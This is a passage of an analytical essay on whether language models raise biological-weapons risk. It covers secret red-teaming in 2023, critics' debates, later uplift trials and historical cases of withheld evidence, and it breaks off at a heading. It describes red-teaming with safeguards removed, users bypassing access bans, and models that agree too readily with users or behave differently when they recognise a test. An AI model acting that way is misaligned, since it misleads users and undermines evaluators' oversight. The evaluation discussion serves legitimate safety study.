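About five weeks later, Casagrande's statement to Schumer's forum made it possible to apply that criticism to the study. Older versions of the models had done worse on Gryphon's questions, so the red-teaming could have produced a reassuring result about what the models knew, but not about whether they were more useful than a search engine.

The limits Casagrande acknowledged match the two tests in 1a3orn's essay, though he did not mention 1a3orn. He said that red-teaming could not show whether the knowledge was enough for an attack, which is the blocker principle. His point about search engines and libraries is the principle of substitution.

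This came from a man whose firm had written the questions and who had been "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could do. He had seen the private material and still thought it did not settle the comparison.

Anthropic's July post is consistent with this, but a reader could easily miss it. The company introduced its comparison to the internet with "we think" and mentioned the missing search-engine experiment only two paragraphs later, under the heading of future research. Casagrande stated the limitation directly, but only after Amodei had testified and Biden had signed the executive order.

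Casagrande wanted larger experiments partly because they would identify which kinds of information helped attackers most. Developers could use that knowledge to design better safeguards, but publishing it would be dangerous. So the experiment that critics wanted would have produced new findings to keep secret, although its main result, the difference between the two groups, could probably have been public.

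### Present models and future ones

Several people who replied to 1a3orn's essay thought it attacked a claim the policy paper did not make. One commenter, elifland, pointed out that the paper did not recommend banning existing open models. Seger and colleagues had written in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky or making predictions about the next generation.

1a3orn admitted that the essay should have paid more attention to this distinction, but replied that the paper was inconsistent about it. Elsewhere, right after quoting Anthropic, Seger and colleagues said it was "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to make extreme risks real. They also wanted governments to prepare measures such as licensing and penalties.

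The two passages don't contradict each other, because an assumption made for planning is not quite a prediction. But the recommendations depended heavily on the assumption. Seger and colleagues supported it with both the general pace of AI progress and Anthropic's findings, and readers could check only the pace of progress.

If the warning was about future models, critics needed to know how fast models were improving at the relevant biology. They could not refute it by showing that a chatbot in 2023 was no better than Google. Gryphon had measured the improvement by comparing older and newer versions, but Casagrande did not publish its size. Secrecy therefore hindered outside checks of the forecast more than checks of the claim about existing models.

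### Is convenience enough?

An author of a second study, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, also replied. Participants in that study had questioned an openly released model with its safeguards removed, and again there was no comparison group working without a model. The author agreed that including one would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed it and decided against it. The author also accepted that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

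The same author thought 1a3orn had misunderstood why language models are useful. The author saw them as cheap expert tutors that can explain a difficult idea or help someone design an experiment, even if every fact involved is already in a textbook. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that the models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical or general biological research in the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

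1a3orn expected language models to speed up laboratory work in a general way, much as spreadsheets had, and thought the world would probably still be better off if everyone's work, including that of terrorists, became 40 per cent faster. 1a3orn also imagined a world in which nobody invented effective internet search until 2020. Researchers there could have warned that search engines make dangerous knowledge easier to find, but few people would have thought that a good enough reason to ban them.

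The author's reply weakens the principle of substitution as a yes-or-no test. People give up on tedious searches, so a model might matter even if it produces no new facts. But this makes a comparison group more necessary, because only an experiment can measure how much the convenience helps. 1a3orn's 40 per cent was an illustration, and neither side had a measured figure to replace it.

### Kaufman and evidence that people cannot share

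Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio but had not written either study, agreed with 1a3orn that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk. But he thought the essay had ignored a reason biosecurity researchers might believe more than they could prove in public. Many of them have evidence they consider too dangerous to share, and it has shaped their views along with the public evidence.

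Kaufman called this "a really difficult epistemic environment", because people can misinterpret a secret example and, he implied, nobody else could notice the mistake. He did not treat the secrecy as a reason to trust them.

1a3orn agreed with most of this but thought that asking a democracy to legislate on secret evidence was an extraordinary request, and argued that an organisation doing so "need[s] to be absolutely above reproach". 1a3orn said the organisation should make the reasoning it can publish very clear, say what would prove it wrong, and avoid claiming too much. It should also invite trusted opponents to work with it, and pay them for their time.

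Kaufman doubted that relying on secret information was so extraordinary in matters of security, where laws on spying and nuclear secrets often depend on what intelligence agencies know. Another commenter replied by citing the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of secret information that appeared when leaders wanted it. Kaufman still thought 1a3orn's proposals were valuable and said he would welcome them from biosecurity groups.

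He then set out the argument for making developers liable for harm done with models they release openly:

- Models without safeguards will soon pass both of 1a3orn's tests, if they don't already.
- Safeguards may keep a finished model from giving dangerous help.
- Anyone can easily remove the safeguards from a model whose developer has released it openly.
- Liability would encourage developers to build safeguards that users can't remove, and to estimate the risk of misuse before they release a model.

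As far as Kaufman knew, only the first step depended on information that would be hazardous to publish, so people could debate the other three openly. Even for the first step, he thought researchers could make progress fairly safely by running more thorough evaluations than SecureBio's. If he was right, Anthropic and Gryphon could have published the argument for their policy requests and withheld only the evidence for the first step.

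Part of this disagreement may have been cultural, since many of the people reading Anthropic's claims came from software. Kaufman's August 2023 post, *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, described how people in computer security value curiosity about flaws and resent companies that hide them or silence researchers. He thought this approach had worked very well for software, and that someone with that background would find biosecurity's habit of staying quiet very strange.

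### Officials and academics

*AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay for a policy audience, similarly complained that neither Amodei's testimony nor the Centre for the Governance of AI's paper cited much evidence. It argued that "the public deserves to know more" because the proposals could greatly affect open-source developers and science. It also argued that if equipment and materials are the harder obstacles, governments should screen DNA orders and check the customers of automated laboratories before they regulate software.

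Peppin and colleagues quoted a US government commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which wrote in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a biological weapon. This hardly differs from Anthropic's judgment that the present effect was probably small. But the commission's reason was that the models provided no information beyond what was already on the internet, whereas Amodei had testified that they could fill in some steps that nobody could find on Google.

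Someone with access to Gryphon's questions could have investigated that disagreement without a large experiment, by searching online for the answers that supposedly weren't there. Outsiders couldn't, because they didn't know which answers Amodei meant.

Some members of Congress showed concern about the quality of AI safety research in general. On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to the director of NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. Valerie Foushee's office, in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), presented the letter as a call for diligence in funding such research. Amodei had suggested that NIST oversee AI model testing, so its research standards mattered to his proposals. But the letter's announced subject was much broader than biology, so it is weak evidence that these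 members doubted the biological warnings.

In December 2024 Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and concluded that it did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk, and that researchers had often been vague about their methods. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" compared with the internet for its Claude 3 model, released in 2024, but Peppin and colleagues could not find how many people took part, what expertise they had, or whether the difference was statistically significant. Gryphon had taken part in three of the four red-teaming studies they listed, so even the newer evidence depended heavily on one contractor.

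Peppin and colleagues also found no study that connected access to information with the later stages of an attack, such as obtaining materials and doing laboratory work. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and materials. The first studies to add comparison groups did not fill this gap because they tested planning or access to information, not the making of a biological threat, as Walsh (2024) pointed out about RAND's and OpenAI's studies.

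An important limitation of their review is that it covered only public evidence. If developers keep their most alarming results private, reviewers of published work will tend to find little cause for alarm. Some of its authors also worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that could be affected by strict rules on models. Neither point undermines their criticism of the missing comparisons, because Casagrande had made the same criticism with access to the private material.

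### What secrecy hid and what nobody had measured

Unpublished measurements and measurements that nobody has made need different remedies, although critics often treated them as one problem. A developer can show a withheld figure to an outside expert, but someone has to pay for an experiment that hasn't been done. The table separates the two as of the end of 2023.

| What a reader needed | Did it exist? | Why outsiders lacked it |
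|---|---|---|
| How often the models answered correctly | Almost certainly | Withheld |
| The accuracy that would make answers dangerous | Yes, Anthropic and its experts had defined it | Withheld |
| How much newer models had improved | Yes, Gryphon had tested older versions | Withheld, except for the direction |
| Whether the answers were already online | Partly, as the experts' judgment | Withheld, along with the questions |
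| What a "small" effect meant | Only as a judgment | Anthropic did not explain it, and nobody had measured the effect |
| Results from a large comparison group | No, only RAND's preliminary experiment | Nobody had done it |
| Time and effort needed without a model | No reliable figures | Nobody had measured it well |
| How often missing knowledge stops attackers | No, only historical cases and opinions | Nobody had measured it |

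More openness in 2023 could have made Amodei's forecast much easier to judge, because the withheld items mostly concern what the models knew and how quickly they were improving. The central claim was about what difference a model would make to a person. That had not been measured, so the claim would still have been an expert opinion.

Officials could have learned this without seeing anything hazardous by asking whether anyone had given the same task to a large group of people with a search engine and no chatbot. Amodei could have answered in the open hearing without helping an attacker.

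## Did later studies bear out the 2023 warnings?

Later studies mostly supported two of the claims in the 2023 warnings. Chatbots of that year gave people little measurable help in planning a biological attack, and the models' knowledge of biology then improved very quickly. Public evidence still doesn't settle the most alarming claim, Amodei's forecast that, between mid-2025 and mid-2026, models without guardrails might supply everything an attacker didn't know. By 2025 unguarded models were helping novices write much better plans, but in the largest laboratory trial, novices with a chatbot completed the core work no more often than novices without one.

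### The first comparisons

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a comparison of the kind critics had wanted. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported on 15 teams of three researchers. Each team had seven weeks to plan an attack on paper in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Four experts in biology and four in security marked the plans on a nine-point scale. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two sets of marks and took the square root, so a plan had to be reasonable on both counts to score well.

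The main analysis covered 12 teams with similar mixes of skills. Plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, slightly below the 3.52 for teams without one, and a gap that small could easily arise by chance. The experts considered none of the plans satisfactory.

With so few teams, the study could detect only a difference of about one point or more. Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues had added three unusual teams. Two knew little about biology or chatbots and scored near the bottom, while the third, made up of skilled jailbreakers, wrote the best plan of all. Their success came mostly from reading published research carefully, and their plan did not go through the final round of marking, which had lowered the other teams' scores.

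Both chatbots still had their safeguards, and one refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The experiment therefore did not test Anthropic's claim about a model without safeguards.

OpenAI came closer to testing that in a trial described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. It gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Gryphon wrote the tasks, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

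Access to the model raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the model did not save time. OpenAI called the effect a mild uplift at most, but said it did not know how large a gain would have to be to matter.

Both results fit Anthropic's judgment in July 2023 that the effect was probably small, but they don't show that it was zero, because neither trial was large enough to detect a modest improvement. Walsh thought RAND may have overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when its teams had only written plans. Elsewhere in their report, Mouton and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their results could not disprove the existence of a risk.

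The December 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues covered both chatbots and specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules, and found the research on both immature. That fairly described the public evidence at the time, but most of the evidence about stronger models did not exist yet.

### Casagrande's account of the RAND experiment

In December 2023, Casagrande told Schumer's forum that teams with an AI model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", but not the scientific side. The following month, Mouton and colleagues reported no significant difference on either.

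Casagrande and RAND were almost certainly describing the same experiment. Casagrande said RAND had run it with his team at Gryphon. In RAND's published study, 18 of the 45 planners and two of the eight markers came from Gryphon, and the design matches his description. At the end of January, OpenAI wrote that it knew of no other comparison between a language model and existing resources. Mouton and colleagues did not mention Casagrande's statement or explain the discrepancy.

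The table gives their average scores for the 12 main teams. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| | Internet only | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Both chatbots | Difference with a chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
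| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |
| Overall viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The two accounts agree on biology. On operations, the teams with chatbot A scored 0.88 points higher, and none did worse than the internet-only team in the same scenario. But the p-value for that gain was 0.14, and the teams with chatbot B scored slightly below the internet-only teams.

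Casagrande may have meant "significantly" in its everyday sense, or been thinking mainly of chatbot A. He may also have seen earlier scores, since the experts revised theirs at a two-day meeting. Counting different teams does not explain the discrepancy, because adding the three unusual ones reduces the operational gain from 0.31 to 0.23. A more sensitive test does not explain it either, because comparing each chatbot A team with the internet-only team in its own scenario still gives a p-value of about 0.10.

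Senators had therefore heard about a benefit that the published numbers do not establish. Casagrande had cautioned that the finding was preliminary, but he gave no scores. With the averages in the table, a Senate aide could have seen that the operational gain came from four teams using only one of the two chatbots.

The discrepancy weakens the evidence that models were already helping in 2023, but it does not affect Casagrande's forecast, which he based on Gryphon's separate comparison of older and newer models.

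### The growth in knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio introduced in spring 2025, is the clearest public measure of what happened after the warnings. Its questions concern practical problems in virology laboratories, and SecureBio tried to choose ones that people could not simply look up. Each question comes with several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks out every true one. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the experts, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026).

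Anthropic's models improved just as much. The company reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that Claude had gone from below the experts' average on this test to comfortably above it within a year. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found the same pattern in other public biology tests. Models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 but were clearly ahead on most of the tests by mid-2025. OpenAI announced in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) that GPT-5 had devised changes that made one common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient.

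Amodei and Casagrande were right that the models' abilities would grow quickly, but Casagrande's timetable was too short. He had suggested that models that could truly aid misuse might be available in 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic still judged that its models could not reliably guide a novice through key practical steps.

It is also hard to tell from a high score how dangerous a model is. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Ho and Berg thought a low score was good evidence that a model added little risk, but that a high score was very ambiguous.

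### Better plans on paper

Anthropic changed its assessment in May 2025, about two months before the start of the period Amodei had warned about. When it released Claude Opus 4, it activated stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic said it was acting as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not concluded that it could.

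The company later described some of the evidence in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer errors that would have caused the plan to fail.

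Anthropic presented this as an important update to RAND's result and pointed out that models had improved substantially since 2023. That improvement probably explains part of the difference between the results. Refusals may explain some of it too, because RAND's teams used chatbots with safeguards, one of which kept refusing to help, whereas Anthropic had removed the safeguards from Claude. Separating the two effects would require giving a 2023 model without safeguards to people doing the same task.

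Outsiders also had trouble interpreting Anthropic's scores. Ho and Berg noted that the company had not published its marking scheme. Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of the internet group's score, which it put at 25 per cent. Ho and Berg wondered whether a fivefold threshold meant participants would have to score 125 per cent, and could not find out whether the scale went that high. They accepted that some details might be dangerous to publish, but did not think this explained why developers left out basic facts such as the range of possible scores.

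Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating the safeguards. A company needs less evidence to take a precaution than to claim that a danger is real. They did not find strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thought it plausible enough that a developer could not dismiss it.

In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the "high" level of biological risk in its own safety framework, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out multi-step research. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the rating meant OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how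 strong its safeguards should be.

An independent experiment supported the view that models now helped novices with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biological experience difficult questions and computer-based tasks, sometimes with several leading models and sometimes with only the internet. The models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times the internet-only level. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 27.7 per cent, more than the experts.

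The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that people were not using them as well as they could. Safeguards didn't seem to be the reason, since 89.6 per cent of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. But most of the written tests depended on only ten people, and answering questions well is very different from making anything.

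### Novices in a laboratory

In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory experiment in which eight people attempted basic procedures. It found no uplift from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people thought.

A much larger trial the next year gave little support to that idea. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. Everyone worked alone on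 five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference was not significant.

This is weaker evidence against the warnings than it looks, because hardly anyone succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

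There were also signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. When they pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore plausibly reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it.

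The models frequently made mistakes when participants asked which materials to use, and novices often couldn't spot them. Casagrande had expected the next generation of models to overcome such errors, but two years later the errors still hindered participants. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would not get, so some things were easier for them. Other things may have been harder, because an attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work and might be better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warned readers not to treat their result as a worst-case estimate.

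Sentinel Bio, a charity that works on preventing pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, funded the study. Each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The result is more credible because the developers helped to pay for the study and it was published even though it gave the least support to their warnings.

The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' experiment is striking because participants in both studies used models of the same generation. The models more than tripled novices' accuracy on a computer, but any benefit in the laboratory was too small to show up in the final results. Computer-based tests are much cheaper and faster, so developers are likely to keep relying on them for most decisions about new models.

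### Decisions in 2026

Developers nevertheless became more worried about their newest models. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it applied the Level 3 safeguards because of abilities the model had demonstrated. Nine months earlier, it had said only that it could not rule out such abilities in Opus 4.

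Anthropic did not think Opus 4.6 needed Level 4 safeguards, which it had not yet fully defined. It also said it did not know how the uplift it measured in tests would translate to the real world. In biology red-teaming, the latest models from Anthropic and Google generally helped experts work faster but confused novices, partly because the models agreed too readily with users' suggestions.

By September 2026 Anthropic was more concerned about trained scientists. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it said that its 2025 models had been far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could not say the same of its current models, and it had restricted a wide range of biological questions on the newest ones, including Claude Fable 5.

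This danger differs from the one Level 3 addresses, which is that novices might recreate known weapons. A model that fails to teach a beginner to work in a laboratory can still save a virologist months of effort. Casagrande warned about both kinds of user in 2023.

### Research with an unclear purpose

In the same publication, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Two involved work that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved a virus's ability to evade the immune system, and two involved toxins. The users had all bypassed Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic did not name the institutions, countries or techniques. It also did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, because the same work could lead to vaccines or medicines.

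Anthropic estimated how much Claude had helped in only some of the cases. Its filters stopped one request, for help with a grant application. A researcher working on another virus could use only Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with data analysis, study planning and writing. But Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a third scientist in about an hour. The filters also let most of the toxin research through, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

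These cases show that capable scientists want to use American models for sensitive work and will go to some trouble to do so. They don't show that Claude brought anyone closer to a weapon, and Anthropic said they were not evidence of an imminent threat. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

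As in 2023, the qualifications were easy to lose. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred in its first sentence to "several potential plots", but later said that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that the situation was "incredibly nuanced".

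Readers could not judge the scientists' purpose for themselves because Anthropic had withheld the details that might have helped. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that it was uncomfortable for companies to make such judgments for society without democratic oversight.

### How close did Amodei's forecast come?

Amodei's forecast held up well on knowledge. By the start of his window, models were outscoring most virologists on a difficult test, and a model without safeguards was helping people write plans with far fewer fatal errors. "All the missing pieces" was a much stronger claim, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial clearly still lacked some of them. That trial ended in August 2025, within the first weeks of the window, so it provides little evidence about the models of mid-2026, which were considerably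 more capable.

The wording also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Amodei spoke of "a substantial risk" without giving a probability, and a substantial risk may never materialise. He could fairly say that events had supported his forecast, but a critic could reply that almost any outcome short of complete stagnation would have been consistent with what he wrote.

Even where Amodei was right, the senators had little reason to be confident of it in 2023, because they would probably have heard much the same testimony if progress on Gryphon's questions had already been levelling off. The 2025 test scores don't change that, though they do count in favour of his judgment. Still, one broadly successful forecast is a short track record, and Casagrande's timetable was wrong.

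Amodei warned about what would happen without appropriate guardrails, and the leading developers then strengthened theirs, which also makes his warning harder to test. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the models may have been less useful to attackers than people feared, or nobody may have tried. Biological attacks are so rare that we could learn almost nothing from a few years without one. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over half a century.

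Testing models with their safeguards removed, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, is the direct way to check the warnings. Outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to do the same with the most capable models. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which they seem increasingly able to do, according to Transformer.

Openly released models are the main exception, since anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and study what it does. Their developers have often published the least about biological risk. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no information on whether Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI had tested their models for it.

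## How did earlier reliance on withheld biological evidence turn out?

In two well-documented cases, officials relied on biological evidence that the public could not see, with very different results. In 2012 an American advisory board that had read two unpublished papers on bird flu dropped its advice to keep the details secret. In 2003 the United States told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. That claim rested mostly on the word of an informant who had made the story up and whom American analysts could not question. Neither case closely matches the 2023 briefings, mainly because a private company held the evidence in 2023. Both cases are well known because they went badly or caused a public row, so they can't show how often withheld evidence is wrong.

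### Two papers on bird flu

In autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers to the journals Science and Nature. Both teams had created altered bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Bird flu rarely infected humans, but about 60 per cent of those with known infections had died. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had funded both studies.

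The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish the papers. Its members were outside scientists, lawyers and public health experts. One of them, David Relman, tested a chatbot for an unnamed AI company more than a decade later. The board could only advise because it had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

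The acting chair described the first votes, held in November 2011, in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012). The members unanimously opposed publishing the papers in full. By a split vote, they recommended redacted versions that would announce the main results but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments.

The members explained their reasons in a joint article, included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the potential harm of full publication was unusually great and outweighed the benefits. Publishing a redacted paper would still warn the world that bird flu might become able to spread between mammals, which nobody had known for certain.

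### The plan to share the details

Redaction could hinder laboratories watching for dangerous changes in bird flu, because they might need the missing details. When NIH announced the board's advice on 20 December, it said the government was working on a way to give secure access to people with a legitimate need.

Within two months, a meeting called by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that the plan to redact the papers would not work in this case. The 22 participants, who included the researchers and representatives of countries where bird flu was circulating, met in Geneva in February 2012 and read both the full and redacted papers under tight security.

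Nobody had decided who would qualify to see the withheld details or which organisation would choose the recipients. The details would have to reach laboratories around the world, any of which could leak them. Countries would also need to agree on who was liable if something went wrong. Some participants doubted that redaction would hide much, because the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

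The law was another obstacle. The WHO group thought complex national and international legislation would make it hard to set up a system quickly, and the American board later wrote that many of the open questions were legal, but did not list them. Export controls may have been among them. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* warned that these controls might affect even open publication of the papers.

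Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, WHO's member states had agreed that countries with dangerous flu viruses should share samples and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Members of the American board worried that other countries would see redaction as the United States keeping useful health information to itself.

Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

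### The reversal in March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. This time the members could speak to the researchers in person, and they questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. They also received unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in the wild and a classified briefing from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center.

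All 18 voting members now favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, provided the team first made some scientific clarifications.

According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), most board members thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. These members also thought the findings could help health officials monitor the virus and prepare for a pandemic.

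The six dissenters had read the same paper by Fouchier and concluded that someone could use it directly to do harm. They thought his altered virus appeared as dangerous as the original. They also doubted that the findings would help much with monitoring, because viruses in nature might evolve differently and existing systems were too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain. With full access to the evidence, the two sides still disagreed, but each could say exactly where it thought the other was wrong.

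People without access had made a simpler mistake. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's institute for infectious diseases, told senators that many people wrongly believed the virus had killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.

It is hard to tell how much the members changed their minds about the danger and how much they ran out of alternatives. Berns emphasised the failure of the sharing plan, whereas the board emphasised the new information in its report. Without a way to share the details privately, members had to choose between giving them to everyone and withholding them from people who might need them. Both the majority and the dissenters said a system of controlled access was critically needed, and the board urged the government to develop one quickly.

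### A complaint about the process

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, sent NIH a six-page letter about the meeting. The letter soon leaked, and CIDRAP News quoted it at length in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm ran the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but Maher reported the same central charge for Nature in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

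Osterholm wrote that NIH had designed the agenda "to produce the outcome that occurred", although he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. The experts who spoke about how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also complained that the board heard from nobody who worked on the front line of bird flu control. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said Osterholm had made "very valid points".

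Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP News in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said NIH had sent members the draft agenda a week before the meeting and could find no comments on it from Osterholm. The board was itself a panel of experts, and officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had covered monitoring and control.

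At a hearing on 26 April, Keim conceded part of the complaint (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). He agreed that the list of witnesses was biased, since the main ones wanted their work published. He did not think this mattered much, because scientists are used to questioning each other's results.

Osterholm called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, but Patterson said that many members found it thorough. Keim told the senators that most members were academics who "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". They could not examine the data or the assumptions, because the supporting material was classified at a higher level than the briefing. Many came away with the impression that publishing the papers in full would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding them would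 probably cause political damage abroad. Keim thought the briefing greatly affected their decisions.

The board could examine the biology but had only a summary of the intelligence, so in judging whether anyone was likely to misuse the papers, its members were in much the same position as the senators who heard Amodei in 2023.

The health secretary accepted the board's recommendations in April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. Other virologists could then check what the experiments had shown, but they could not tell from the papers whether the majority had judged the risk of misuse correctly. Two years later, Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

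### An informant nobody could question

When 1a3orn's critics and supporters argued about secret evidence in 2023, one of them brought up the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The biological part of that claim depended heavily on one man.

An Iraqi chemical engineer whom intelligence agencies called Curveball told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. The fullest official account of the case is the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. The commission did not name the foreign service, but Drogin and Goetz identified it as Germany's BND in an investigation for the Los Angeles Times.

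The Germans refused to let American officers question their source, saying he would not speak to Americans. They passed summaries of their own interviews to a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch did not try to check whether he was reliable, because its officials saw their role as passing on information and thought checking was the analysts' job. But analysts could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically plausible, and a well-informed liar could pass both tests.

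There were early warnings about Curveball. An American official met him once, in May 2000, for a medical check on his claim to have witnessed an accident with a biological agent. The official noticed that Curveball seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people who invent stories. Satellite images also showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile units used. CIA analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary one the Iraqis had put up to deceive them.

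### How the doubts got lost

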